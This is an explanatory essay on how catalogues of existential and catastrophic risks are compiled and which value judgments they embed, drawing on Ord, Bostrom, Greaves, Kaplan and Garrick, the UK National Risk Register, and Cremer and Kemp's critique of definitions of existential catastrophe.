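# How catalogues of existential risks are assembled and what value judgments they embed

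## What risk catalogues are and how values can enter them

A risk catalogue is an organised list of possible disasters, usually with a judgment of how likely each one is and how much harm it would do. Scholars, governments and insurers keep different kinds. Scholars who study existential risk (the chance of human extinction or some other permanent loss of humanity's long-term prospects) build taxonomies, which sort dangers by outcome, cause or the system that fails. Governments keep risk registers, which score possible emergencies for likelihood and impact. Insurers use catastrophe models, computer programs that simulate many possible disasters and calculate the financial loss from each.

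Most of the work behind such a catalogue is technical. People measure river levels, count warheads and test how roofs behave in high wind. They also have to decide what counts as a disaster, whose losses to include and how unlikely an event must be before they can ignore it. These are value judgments, or choices about what matters, to whom and how much, and no measurement can settle them. Philosophers and risk analysts have argued since the late 1940s over how much of an assessment depends on such choices, and whether an expert can supply the facts and leave the value judgments to someone else.

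### Three catalogues and the decisions behind them

Probably the best-known catalogue of existential risks is a table in *The Precipice* (2020), by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. It lists his personal estimates of the chance that each of a range of hazards will cause an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. He puts the chance at one in a million for an asteroid strike and one in ten for "unaligned" AI, roughly AI whose goals conflict with human values. The field behind these estimates is young and geographically narrow. Sundaram and Mani (2025), in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, found only 455 documents on existential risk up to 2024 in Scopus, a large database of academic publications. Authors in the United States and Britain accounted for 64.8% of the literature they counted, while authors in Africa accounted for 1.1%.

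The table's likely users are researchers, donors and people choosing a career, many of them in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. They want to know which danger should get the next researcher or grant. Ord has also advised larger institutions, including the World Health Organization and the World Bank, according to the Los Angeles Review of Books.

The UK National Risk Register is for people who plan over shorter periods. The Cabinet Office, which coordinates emergency planning, derives it from the classified National Security Risk Assessment. The current edition, the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out on 14 July and is written for emergency planners, businesses and voluntary organisations. It has 87 standalone risks and eight linked scenarios, according to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register*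 (2026). The guide advises companies, for example, to check that critical sites have working backup generators in case the national grid fails, and to plan for long staff absences in a pandemic.

Because of that purpose, officials include only acute risks, which are discrete events that need an emergency response. They assess chronic risks, the continuing problems that do lasting damage, in a separate exercise. The Cabinet Office's *About the National Risk Register*, written for the 2023 edition, explains that this separation was meant to make the register easier for emergency planners to use. In February 2026, a parliamentarian asked whether the next edition would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. The minister Dan Jarvis replied in the written answer *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that officials keep the register's risks under review so that it has the best scenarios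 for emergency preparedness, and that AI was already included among the chronic risks.

An insurer with policies on houses in Florida has perhaps a few decades of claims to go on, and most of those years passed without a major storm. So it licenses a hurricane model, usually from a specialist firm such as Verisk or Moody's RMS, which simulates many thousands of possible years of storms and estimates what each would cost on the policies the insurer holds. The insurer uses the results to set premiums and to decide how much reinsurance (insurance for insurers) to buy and how much capital to keep in reserve.

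The three catalogues inform different decisions, so they can disagree without any of them being wrong. The British government calls COVID-19 the most significant risk to have occurred in recent years. Ord writes in *The Precipice Revisited*, a 2024 update to the book, that "Covid was not an existential risk." Both statements hold, since the government plans for outbreaks that overwhelm hospitals and Ord is asking which ones could permanently end humanity's prospects. A hurricane modeller has no use for the extinction case, because there would be no insurance claims to estimate.

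Problems arise when a catalogue's makers are vague about the decision it is meant to inform. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) publishes a National Risk Index. In September 2026 the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that FEMA had taken steps to explain the index's purpose, methods and data, but had not considered what emergency managers would need to apply the results.

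### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

Risk analysts divide the causes of a disaster into three parts. The hazard is what can cause harm, exposure is the people and property in its way, and vulnerability is how easily they are harmed.

The British guide's page on flooding covers hazard, exposure and vulnerability. The hazard in the river scenario that planners use is a flood lasting two weeks in a large urban area. For exposure, the Environment Agency estimates that 6.3 million properties in England are at risk from flooding, which could rise to 8 million by 2050 as the climate changes. Vulnerability varies between households. Age and mobility affect who can get out. A tenant may have no right to fit a flood barrier or move the power sockets higher up the wall, and a household in poverty may not have the money for either.

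Even this simple vocabulary leaves choices open. Measuring flood risk by the number of properties affected gives a holiday cottage the same weight as a care home. Measuring it by insured losses, as an insurer must, leaves out a tenant who loses everything but has no contents insurance. Both measures are accurate and useful to someone, but a reader who takes either one as the size of the flood risk has accepted a view about whose losses matter.

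The split also affects which remedies come to mind. Ord is enthusiastic about better filtration and germicidal light in shared buildings because they would limit the spread of airborne diseases in general, including ones nobody has identified. Someone reading a list of separate diseases, each with its own probability, could easily miss measures that reduce vulnerability to many diseases at once.

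### Risk as a set of triplets

What a catalogue contains, stripped to its bones, is the subject of a definition that engineers still teach. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, begin by separating risk from hazard. The ocean is a hazard. Anyone who crosses it in a rowing boat runs a great risk, and a passenger on a liner runs a small one. To analyse a risk, they argue, is to answer three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what follows if it does. Each answer is a line in a table, and the risk is the whole table:

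*R* = {⟨*sᵢ*, *pᵢ*, *xᵢ*⟩}, *i* = 1, 2, …, *N*

Here *sᵢ* is a scenario, *pᵢ* its probability and *xᵢ* a measure of the damage. Sorting the lines by damage and adding up the probabilities, starting with the worst, gives a curve showing the chance of damage at least as bad as any given amount, which insurers call the exceedance probability. If a town faces a 10% yearly chance of a flood costing £1 million, a 1% chance of one costing £50 million and a 0.1% chance of one costing £1 billion, and never has two in a year, its yearly chance of losing at least £50 million is 1.1%.

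Kaplan and Garrick insist that the curve is the risk, and they object to the common formula "probability times consequence". A one-in-ten chance of ten deaths and a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths both equal one expected death, but hardly anyone would consider them the same. Treating them as equal is a judgment about how much worse a huge disaster is than a small one. Damage may also come in several kinds, such as lives and property. Then *x* is a list of numbers, and somebody has to decide how to trade them off before making a single ranking.

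Kaplan and Garrick hold that the probability in a risk assessment depends on the observer. They give the example of a man in Los Angeles who had a rattlesnake put in his mailbox. Not knowing about the snake, he would say that reaching in for his letters was not risky. Ord's update on climate change also depends on what the observer knows. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change used to estimate that doubling carbon dioxide would cause between 1.5°C and 4.5°C of warming, with about a one-in-six chance of more. It has since narrowed the likely range to 2.5°C to 4°C. Ord lowers his estimate of existential risk partly for this reason, though the atmosphere is no less sensitive than it was. Kaplan and Garrick don't consider such estimates arbitrary, because they think two rational people with identical evidence must assess a risk identically.

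That may be true of *p*, but it is much less plausible for the other two columns. Listing what can "go wrong" requires an idea of what counts as wrong, and evidence does not determine the unit in which to measure damage. Kaplan and Garrick leave both choices to whoever fills in the table.

The definition also assumes that the list of scenarios is complete. Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 American assessment of nuclear accidents, objected that any real list is finite while the possibilities are infinite, so the accidents to fear are the ones left out. Kaplan and Garrick reply that every alternative to building reactors has the same problem. They propose adding a line, *s*ₙ₊₁, for everything nobody has thought of, and giving it a probability like any other. The evidence for that probability is that no such event has happened yet, since it would otherwise already be on the list.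 Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, can take account of this. TU Delft's online textbook *Probabilistic Risk Analysis* still teaches both the triplet and the extra line.

The extra line helps quite a lot with common mishaps. An event with a one-in-ten yearly chance has only about a 0.5% chance of not happening for fifty years, so fifty years without it are strong evidence against it. For an event with a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance, the figure is 95%, so the same fifty years are almost no evidence against it. The estimate then depends almost entirely on the analyst's starting assumption, and the disasters in an existential-risk catalogue are mostly of this rare kind. Kaplan and Garrick also explain how to estimate the frequency of the unknown scenario, but not its damage. Specialists have not resolved this since. Tosoni, Salo and Zio (2018), in *Scenario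 Analysis for the Safety Assessment of Nuclear Waste Repositories*, report that their field has no consensus even on what a comprehensive set of scenarios would be.

Different kinds of catalogue treat unforeseen risks differently. Ord includes unforeseen risks of human origin in his table and gives them a probability of one in thirty. The Cabinet Office concedes that nobody can identify every risk, and has the government build general capabilities for consequences that many emergencies share, such as mass casualties or the loss of essential services. An insurer can write exclusions into the policy.

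### Can experts report the facts and leave values out?

Nobody disputes that values help decide which questions scientists study and what governments do with the answers. The dispute is about the stage in between, where someone weighs the evidence and reaches a finding. In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that values are unavoidable there too:

1. Scientists, in their work as scientists, accept and reject hypotheses.
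2. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so to accept one a scientist must decide that its probability is high enough.
3. How high is high enough depends on how bad it would be to be wrong, and that is a value judgment.
4. Scientists therefore make value judgments as scientists.

A 0.95 probability that a batch of polio vaccine contains no live virus might be good enough if the batch is going to laboratory mice, but it is too low for children. If wrongly accepting the claim that the batch is safe in this sense is *k* times as bad as wrongly rejecting it, the sensible rule is to accept the claim when its probability exceeds *k*/(*k* + 1). This threshold is 0.95 when *k* is 19 and 0.999 when *k* is 999. Experiments on the vaccine cannot determine *k*. The philosopher Carl Hempel called the danger of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim inductive risk.

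Heather Douglas extended the argument in 2000 with a study of how toxicologists test whether dioxins, a family of industrial pollutants, cause liver cancer in rats. She found that scientists risk error well before they reach a final verdict. They set the level of statistical significance, which determines how many false alarms they tolerate in return for fewer misses. Pathologists decide whether borderline slides of rat liver show cancer. Researchers also choose between a model in which small doses are harmless and one in which every dose does some damage. Errors in these decisions can either expose the public to a carcinogen or burden industry with needless rules. Douglas argues that several people have already weighed these risks against each other before a regulator receives a cancer rate.

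Richard Jeffrey had proposed a solution in 1956. He argued that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses rather than accept or reject them. The laboratory would report a probability of 0.95, and the mouse breeder and the children's clinic would each apply its own threshold.

Rudner had anticipated this argument, and held that anyone who reports a probability of 0.95 accepts the hypothesis that the probability is 0.95. Jeffrey disagreed, because believing something to a certain degree is different from accepting a further claim about that degree. Douglas thinks Jeffrey's answer leads to an endless regress, with a probability for the probability and so on. Jeffrey seems to be right on this narrow point, since people can hold and report a degree of confidence without first working out how confident they are in it.

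The pathologist's judgments are harder to avoid, because an analyst can't calculate a cancer rate until someone has sorted the slides. One remedy is to calculate the rate twice, first counting every doubtful slide as cancer and then counting none, and report the range. That works for a single experiment, but it seems impractical for a whole national register, since the assessment behind the 2023 edition used 25,000 pieces of data.

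Ord's table comes closest to what Jeffrey wanted, bare probabilities for readers to use as they like, but Ord still had to accept other claims to estimate them. One reason Ord did not rate the risk from nuclear war higher was that there is no known scientific pathway from all-out war with present arsenals to human extinction. Whether to find that reassuring is the kind of decision Rudner had in mind, and someone who thought a mistake there would be unforgivable might ask for more evidence first.

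Registers are further from Jeffrey's ideal because their makers do accept and reject hypotheses. Each entry in the British register describes a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst version of a hazard that planners consider plausible after setting highly unlikely versions aside. They have to decide how unlikely a version must be before they exclude it. Excluding too much can leave hospitals short of beds in a disaster, while excluding too little can waste money on stockpiles that nobody uses. It is reasonable to make this decision, but it has the form of Rudner's third step, and stating the remaining probabilities carefully does not remove it.

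### Choosing what to measure

Even if the experts agreed on every probability, they could rank the dangers differently. In 1984 Baruch Fischhoff, Stephen Watson and Chris Hope argued that defining risk is a political act, because the definition expresses somebody's view of which bad consequences matter more. They applied several definitions to six competing energy technologies and found that the risk ranking depended on the definition.

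Which of two risks ranks as worse can depend on how harm is measured, even when the facts are the same. Suppose power source A kills 20 of its workers every year in ordinary accidents, while power source B has on average one accident a century, which kills 500 neighbours, or five people a year. A is four times worse by yearly deaths, but B is far worse by the deadliest single event. If A produces five times as much electricity, B is slightly worse per unit of power, with five deaths to A's four. B also ranks as worse if a neighbour who never agreed to the danger counts for five workers who took the job knowing about it.

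When experts and the public rank hazards differently, one group may be mistaken about the facts, or the two groups may be using different criteria. *Science, Values, & Risk* describes how the US Environmental Protection Agency spent most of its budget on hazardous waste because the public considered toxic dumps the country's most serious environmental threat, while experts rated hazards such as indoor air pollution as more serious for health. The two rankings alone cannot show which explanation is right, so one has to ask people what criteria they used.

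### Open and hidden judgments

It would be pointless to demand a catalogue free of value judgments, and some of these judgments are legitimate. An insurer may count only insured losses, and a government may plan first for its own residents. Readers can reasonably ask that each judgment be visible and that someone with the standing to make it answer for it. The British decision to keep chronic risks out of the register meets the first condition, since officials announced it and gave a reason that others can dispute.

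Value judgments are hidden when they look like technical choices. The US National Academies give the example of choosing which pollutant to assess. An agency can study a narrow class of compounds, such as dioxins, or it can treat chlorine itself as the danger and study the thousands of chlorine-based chemicals to which dioxins belong. Toxicology should inform this choice but cannot determine it, and the two options may lead to very different regulations. The Academies also cite comparisons of coal with nuclear power in the 1970s, which left out the option of slowing the growth in demand for electricity. A reader could check every figure in such a comparison without noticing the omission.

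Hiding a value judgment does harm even when the judgment is a good one. People can vote or lobby against a priority, but they will find it much harder to contest one presented as a finding, because objecting looks like ignorance. But disclosure doesn't justify every judgment; counting deaths in rich countries double would be indefensible even if the analyst announced it.

### The steps in making a catalogue

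Everyone who makes a risk catalogue goes through the same five steps, though not always in this order and often without noting where one step ends and the next begins.

1. Define the harm. Ord counts only the permanent loss of humanity's potential, and an insurer counts claims.
2. Choose the hazards. The makers draw up the list of scenarios, decide how finely to divide it and set the point below which a danger is too small or too improbable to include.
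3. Judge how likely each one is, from past records where they exist and from models or expert opinion where they don't.
4. Score the harm each would do, which means putting deaths, money and disruption on one scale or deciding to keep them apart.
5. Rank the results. A rule turns likelihoods and harms into an order of priority, and a different rule can give a different order. Even a ranking that everyone accepts does not say where the money should go. As Kaplan and Garrick point out, no risk is acceptable or unacceptable in isolation, and a small danger that is cheap to remove may deserve attention before a large one that nobody knows how to reduce.

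## How existential catastrophe is defined

Scholars who list existential catastrophes all include human extinction, but they disagree about which futures that people survive are bad enough to count. Some include a world dictatorship that nobody can ever overthrow, or a comfortable society that never learns to leave the Earth, while others exclude one or both. The choice affects every probability in the catalogue, because a catastrophe is at least as likely under a wider definition as under a narrower one.

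### Extinction and what it leaves out

Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, word the narrowest definition of existential catastrophe as "an event which causes the end of existence of our descendants". They like its clarity and recommend the plain term "extinction risk" wherever it is sufficient.

Defining extinction as an existential catastrophe requires a judgment about whose extinction matters. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) starts with the end of the human species and finds two faults. Our species will inevitably die out, if only because the universe will run out of usable energy, so only an early extinction can be a catastrophe. And if our descendants evolved into a different species, or equally intelligent and sentient beings replaced us, Greaves sees no reason to call that a catastrophe in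 itself. The amended definition therefore concerns the premature extinction of "Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life". Someone who values human beings in particular would reject the amendment and treat a peaceful replacement by conscious machines the same as any other human extinction.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord think defining existential catastrophe as extinction is too narrow. In their example, a totalitarian regime takes over the world and uses mass surveillance to make rebellion impossible. It lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano ruins harvests for decades and everyone starves. If only extinction counts, the eruption is the catastrophe, even though the regime had ruined humanity's prospects long before.

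### Lost potential

The term "existential risk" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who graded risks in *Existential Risks* (2002) by how many people they affect and how badly. For example, a car theft is personal and endurable, while a genocide is local and terminal. An existential risk is both global and terminal, meaning the bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". By this standard, the world wars and the Black Death were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life", because humanity recovered from them.

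Bostrom sorted the outcomes into four classes. Most of them refer to "posthumanity", a future stage in which our descendants have far greater capacities than we do. In a "bang", intelligent life dies out in a fairly sudden disaster. In a "crunch", human life continues but can never develop into posthumanity. In a "shriek", some form of posthumanity arrives, but it is only a very narrow part of what was possible and desirable. In a "whimper", a posthuman civilisation gradually and irrevocably loses nearly everything we value.

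Eleven years later, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) revised both the definition and the classes. It defines an existential risk as one that could either wipe out intelligent life from Earth prematurely or cause the "permanent and drastic destruction" of its chances of "desirable future development". The word "desirable" was new. The four new classes depend on "technological maturity", which Bostrom defines as having nearly as much economic productivity and power over nature as any civilisation could feasibly reach. A mature civilisation could presumably settle space on a large scale, redesign human biology and build artificial minds.

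- **Human extinction:** humanity dies out before reaching technological maturity.
- **Permanent stagnation:** humanity survives without ever reaching it. Civilisation may collapse for good, collapse and recover over and over, or level off at a plateau.
- **Flawed realisation:** humanity reaches maturity in a way that can never be put right and that wastes most of the value it could have had. Bostrom's example is a rich world of machines that have replaced people and have no conscious experience, so that nobody is there to enjoy the wealth.
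- **Subsequent ruination:** humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later loses them permanently.

Bostrom says that extinction and stagnation have purely descriptive criteria, while flawed realisation and ruination require a value judgment. An economist with enough data could indeed establish that a society had stopped short of technological maturity without asking whether life in it was good. But putting stagnation on a list of catastrophes is itself a judgment that stopping short is a terrible loss. Bostrom defends that judgment by arguing that mature technology could support "astronomical numbers of extremely long and fulfilling lives", and accepts that existential catastrophes are not bad by definition.

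*The Precipice* (Ord, 2020) defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", without mentioning technological maturity. Its opening describes what humanity would lose as "our entire future and everything we could become". The book names three forms of catastrophe: extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, and an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives in a terrible form "with little or no value". According to the wiki of the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, Ord distinguishes dystopias that nobody wants, those that some people force on the rest, and those that most of their inhabitants desire. Classifying the last kind as a catastrophe requires a standard of value other than the inhabitants' wishes. Ord deliberately leaves open how the range of possible futures determines humanity's potential, so readers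 have to supply part of that standard themselves.

### Lost expected value

Cotton-Barratt and Ord had already found a problem with defining existential catastrophe in terms of potential. The totalitarian regime might take over but leave humanity a slight chance of escaping. If the takeover is not an existential catastrophe, the term excludes the kind of event that people who study existential risk want to prevent. If it is one and humanity then escapes, the loss was not permanent. They therefore call an event an existential catastrophe if it destroys "a large fraction of expected value". Expected value is the sum of the values of all possible futures, each multiplied by its probability. By "value" they mean whatever we care about and want in the world.

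Greaves turns this into a formula. Let *E*₀ be the expected value of the world's future as things stand, *E*₁ its expected value if the event happens, and *E*₂ its expected value if humanity died out at once and painlessly. The event is an existential catastrophe when

*E*₀ − *E*₁ > *α*(*E*₀ − *E*₂)

where *α* is a large fraction. Extinction is thus the yardstick, and anything nearly as bad qualifies. Suppose that the future is worth 100 units before the takeover, that life under the regime is worth nothing, and that humanity has a 1% chance of escaping and regaining all it lost. The takeover reduces expected value from 100 to 1, which is a catastrophe on any reasonable *α*. If the chance of escape later disappears, the fall from 1 to 0 is a second catastrophe, since it removes everything that was left. If humanity escapes instead, expected value rises from 1 to 100. Cotton-Barratt and Ord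 call such a gain an "existential eucatastrophe", borrowing J. R. R. Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn at the end of a fairy tale.

Greaves suggests 90% for *α* but considers 50% reasonable too. An event that destroyed 60% of the future's expected value would be an existential catastrophe at the 50% threshold but not at 90%, and no evidence could show which threshold is right.

Greaves also argues that *E*₁ should be calculated from what an event would cause, ignoring what it would reveal. If the dictatorship were secretly permanent and its subjects found out only years later, their estimate of the future's value would collapse when they did. A careless reading of the formula would then count the discovery itself as a catastrophe. Greaves also considers a sadist who creates an enormous number of people this century and tortures them all, but leaves no lasting damage. With enough victims,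 the loss of expected value could equal that from extinction. Under Bostrom's definition this is not an existential catastrophe, because it does not permanently damage humanity's potential. Greaves thinks a permanence condition might usefully exclude the case, mainly because nobody expects it to occur.

Greaves concludes that "potential", properly understood, amounts to expected value. Reading it as the best future still open to us would avoid probabilities, but Greaves objects that a dictatorship with a 1% chance of escape would then destroy no potential, because the best possible future would be as good as before. If Greaves is right, anyone applying Ord's definition also needs probabilities for the far future and a way to compare the worth of very different societies.

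### Collapse and death counts

Officials and disaster researchers often prefer definitions that don't refer to humanity's potential. *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues, 2023), a briefing note for the United Nations disaster-reduction office, defines existential risks as events that could cause human extinction or "the irreversible collapse of society worldwide". Sundaram and Mani use nearly the same wording. A permanent dictatorship under which society still functioned would probably not qualify, though Bostrom and Ord treat it as a standard example of existential catastrophe.

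A global catastrophe is less severe than an existential catastrophe in that humanity may recover from it, and authors have proposed numerical thresholds for it. Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković set the threshold at 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of economic loss. A 2016 report for the Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish charity, set it at 10% of the world's population. In 2022 Luke Kemp and colleagues proposed 25% and severe disruption of critical global systems, such as food supply, within a stated period of years or decades.

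About 8.3 billion people are alive, so 10% is 830 million deaths and 25% is more than 2 billion. The lowest threshold is therefore about one-eightieth of the next. The table applies the death-count thresholds to four past disasters. Its figures for COVID-19 come from Stauffer and colleagues, and those for influenza come from Sundaram and Mani.

| Disaster | Deaths | Share of humanity | Over 10 million? | Over 10%? | Over 25%? |
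|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | 6–20 million | 0.1–0.3% | On higher estimates | No | No |
| Second World War | 70–85 million | About 3% | Yes | No | No |
| 1918 influenza | Up to 100 million | Up to 5.4% | Yes | No | No |
| Black Death | Disputed | Disputed | Yes | On most estimates | Disputed |

Sundaram and Mani say the Black Death killed more than half of the world's population. That seems too high, since historians usually give figures of that size for Europe alone. It also conflicts with the reasoning of Kemp and colleagues, who chose a threshold of 25% population loss to separate unprecedented catastrophes from those humanity has already been through. They used 10% for "global decimation", a term that could plausibly apply to the Black Death. If the plague had killed half of humanity, it would have exceeded both thresholds, and a 25% loss would not be unprecedented.

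Stauffer and colleagues use the 10% figure but call it "an arbitrary value", a shorthand for the scale that researchers have in mind. The choice still affects which past events the makers of a catalogue can learn from. A 5% threshold would include the 1918 influenza, on the highest estimate of its death toll, and so give them a global catastrophe within the past 110 years. At 10%, they would have to go back to the fourteenth century, or to a prehistoric population crash that some researchers link to the eruption of Mount Toba and others dispute.

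A fixed number of deaths also becomes a smaller share of humanity as the population grows. Ten million people were probably more than 2% of humanity in 1347 and are about 0.1% today. A threshold based only on the number of deaths doesn't specify how quickly they must occur. Smoking kills 10 million people roughly every year and a half, but few people would call it a global catastrophe in this sense. Bostrom, however, included ageing among global catastrophic risks, a choice that Sundaram and Mani describe as controversial and connect with his philosophical background.

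Definitions without a number avoid some of these oddities. Seth Baum and Itsuki Handoh define a global catastrophe as an event that exceeds the resilience of the global human system and causes a significant, undesirable change in its state. Sundaram and Mani consider this more meaningful than a death count. It is harder to apply, though, because analysts who agree on the death toll can still disagree about whether the event exceeded the system's resilience.

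### A billion years without major technical progress

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) use an example to show how much the leading definitions of existential catastrophe assume. In their example, people learn to share wealth fairly and live within the planet's limits, and do so for a billion years with technology not much better than ours. Death counts don't help in judging this future, because nothing terrible happens to anyone in it.

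Bostrom's 2002 paper classifies a future in which humanity survives but permanently stops progressing as a "crunch". The causes it lists include a stable society that blocks progress and technical difficulties that prove too great, neither of which depends on how people are treated. His 2013 paper classifies the same future as a plateau, a form of permanent stagnation. Bostrom doubts that a plateau would last, since over a long enough time a society is likely either to break through or to collapse. That makes the case improbable, but it doesn't change how he would classify it.

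If only extinction counts, a society that never develops the means to leave Earth could last a billion years without a catastrophe. The Sun will probably make Earth uninhabitable in about that time, and the society's extinction might then count as a catastrophe. Bostrom would call this extinction premature, because humanity had not reached technological maturity. Someone who thinks a species has had a full life if it lasts as long as its planet would disagree. Under the United Nations definition there is also no catastrophe until the end, since society never collapses.

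Ord's definition doesn't make clear whether a fair society that lasts a billion years but can never settle other stars would count as an existential catastrophe. Such a society is neither extinct nor collapsed, and it would be odd to say that it had "little or no value", but it could still be a fraction of what humanity might have become. It has lost most of its potential if that potential includes settling other stars and most of the value lies there, but very little if potential means the chance to go on living well together.

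On the expected-value definition, whether staying on Earth forever counts as an existential catastrophe depends on what we expected beforehand and how we add up value. Someone who expected humanity to destroy itself within a few centuries, and had no hopes of space, would see a guaranteed billion years on Earth as an enormous gain. But staying would count as a catastrophe if value is the sum of all good lives and wider settlement had a real chance, because Bostrom's low estimates are 10¹⁶ lives for a billion years on Earth and 10³⁴ years of human life in the reachable universe. Greaves adds that never settling space may not be an "event", so it need not count as a catastrophe even if it is a great loss. A decision that permanently ruled out settlement could count.

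Whether the plateau is a catastrophe depends on a moral premise about whether good lives that never begin are a loss in the same way as good lives that end early. Someone who thinks they are, and that advanced technology would allow far more or far better lives, has a strong reason to call the plateau a catastrophe. But those who think morality is about how people fare once they exist can find nothing wrong with it, because everyone in this future lives well.

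The disagreement may not change the total risk much, as Bostrom considered crunches much less likely than bangs, but it matters more for policy. Cremer and Kemp point out that people who believe our potential lies in overcoming human biology see a danger in slowing technology down, while others see a danger in speeding it up.

### Cremer and Kemp's critique

When they published the paper, Carla Zoe Cremer worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Luke Kemp at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, so the criticism came from inside the field. They argue that the field's most influential work follows a "techno-utopian approach" that rests on three views. Transhumanism is the view that exploring posthuman ways of living is valuable. Total utilitarianism holds that we should maximise total well-being, regardless of who has it or when they live. Strong longtermism is the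 claim that, at least in some situations, we ought to choose whatever has the best expected effect on the long-run future. Together, these views make the loss of a vast posthuman future the worst thing that could happen.

Cremer and Kemp cite two surveys as evidence that few people hold this combination of views. In one, 23.6% of philosophers identified as consequentialists, the broad family to which utilitarians belong. In the other, a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association with 760 responses, 90% of respondents were men. The transhumanist survey is weak support because it describes people who join such an association, and Cremer and Kemp concede that nobody knows how many others would accept its ideas if asked. They also accept that an unpopular moral theory may be correct, but they think a small and powerful group should not rely on it alone when making choices that affect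 everyone.

The charge fits some definitions better than others. It fits Bostrom's well, since posthumanity and technological maturity are part of his classification, and he openly assumes in the 2013 paper that the value of lives adds up and doesn't depend on when they occur. Ord and Cotton-Barratt avoid such commitments in their wording. Cremer and Kemp reply that people bring the same values back when they apply the definitions. They cite the admiring treatment of expansion into space in the last chapter of *The Precipice*, and the inclusion of permanent collapse, which they take to mean a return to life without agriculture. A reader who cares most about virtue, freedom or equality may not see why such a return must be a catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp give Bostrom some credit, since a reader can reject an explicit transhumanist premise more easily than one hidden in the word "potential".

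Cremer and Kemp's most damaging objection is to the order of Ord's plan. Ord proposes that humanity first reduce existential risk to a low level, and only then begin a "Long Reflection", an extended discussion of what its potential is. They object that nobody can tell whether the threats to humanity's potential are low without already having some idea of what that potential is. The obvious reply is that almost nobody wants a nuclear winter and that an asteroid strike would remove many good options at once. Cremer and Kemp accept this for extinction and a few other outcomes. Beyond those, they think, protecting one good future will often mean giving up another, and people with different values will choose differently.

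They also complain that the definitions are too vague for a risk assessment that others could repeat, because it is unclear how much potential humanity must lose and how likely it must be that the loss is permanent. Bostrom gives no figure for "drastic", and Greaves's range for *α* shows how much two careful readers could disagree.

Cremer and Kemp propose studying the ethics of extinction and of different kinds of society separately from the causes of global catastrophe and human extinction. A scientist could then estimate the chance that a pandemic kills everyone without first deciding how valuable the far future is. The separation would also help prevent a common error. Cremer and Kemp note that journalists have repeatedly reported Ord's one-in-six estimate as the chance of extinction, although it also includes collapse and dystopia.

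### Replies from other moral views

People don't have to be utilitarians to care about human survival, and Bostrom lists several other reasons to care. The philosopher Robert Adams sees the future of humanity as a shared project to which we owe some loyalty, and extinction would end it. We may have a duty to pass on what earlier generations left us. Extinction would also frustrate the strong preferences of people now alive, and most of the world's population would probably want to prevent it after thinking it over. Many religious believers would regard destroying the human species as an offence against its creator.

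Cremer and Kemp accept much of this. They cite Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who argues that extinction would be wrong because of the suffering and psychological trauma it could cause, without counting the loss of unborn people. But they argue that the reasons against killing everyone do not show that stagnation is a disaster, or that most of what matters lies in the distant future. That seems right, since Adams's project could continue for a billion years on one planet, although Bostrom would say that stagnation drastically limited its scope.

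Greaves's survey of the literature shows that people also disagree about how bad extinction would be. On some "person-affecting" theories, which judge outcomes by how they affect particular people, it is unclear how bad a painless extinction would be. On theories that give priority to preventing suffering, it may not be bad at all, and some writers think humans harm other animals so much that our early extinction would be good. People with these views could still regard a permanent totalitarian takeover as a catastrophe. So a definition limited to extinction is more neutral than one based on potential, but some readers will think it leaves out the worst cases and keeps a less serious one.

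Defenders can also reply that "potential" doesn't have to be defined in utilitarian terms. Cotton-Barratt and Ord define value so broadly that it could include justice, knowledge or the survival of particular cultures, and Greaves allows that a large enough loss of something other than welfare could be an existential catastrophe. Bostrom adds that since we may be badly wrong about what is valuable, we should keep our options open and improve our ability to choose among them. Cremer and Kemp answer that we presumably want to keep only the good options, and that we have to know something about value to identify them.

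This reply answers the objection that only utilitarians can use the definition. But a utilitarian and an egalitarian could both adopt Ord's wording and still compile different lists of risks. A probability of "existential catastrophe" therefore means little to a reader who doesn't know which interpretation of "potential" it is based on.

Critics have also questioned how attractive the low-technology future is. In an online discussion of *Democratising Risk*, one reader objected that a world without industry would mean 48.6% of children dying young, which is hard to reconcile with human potential on any view. Another replied that such a future was tenable under some moral codes but not others. The objection is strong against giving up industry but much weaker against the billion-year plateau, where people could keep the vaccines and clean water they already have.

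### What lay people think about extinction

The leading definitions of existential risk depend on a judgment like one the philosopher Derek Parfit made in 1984. He asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. In a passage that Bostrom quotes, Parfit argues that the difference between the two wars is "very much greater" than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the second war would prevent the rest of human history. He expected most people to think the opposite.

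In 2019 Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber put a similar comparison to people in Britain and the United States. Participants thought humanity should prevent its own extinction, but most did not consider extinction uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that left some survivors. More of them judged it uniquely bad when an animal species was at stake, when extinction involved less direct harm to people, or when the researchers prompted them to think about long-term consequences. Participants also tended to judge extinction uniquely bad when told that survivors would go on to build a utopia.

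Schubert and colleagues concluded that people concentrate on the immediate deaths and suffering unless something draws their attention to the future. The results fit that conclusion, but they don't show that people's answers after a prompt are their real views. Cremer and Kemp observe that how far lay people and specialists agree depends heavily on how the survey frames the question. The participants in Schubert and colleagues' study also came from the two countries that dominate the academic literature.

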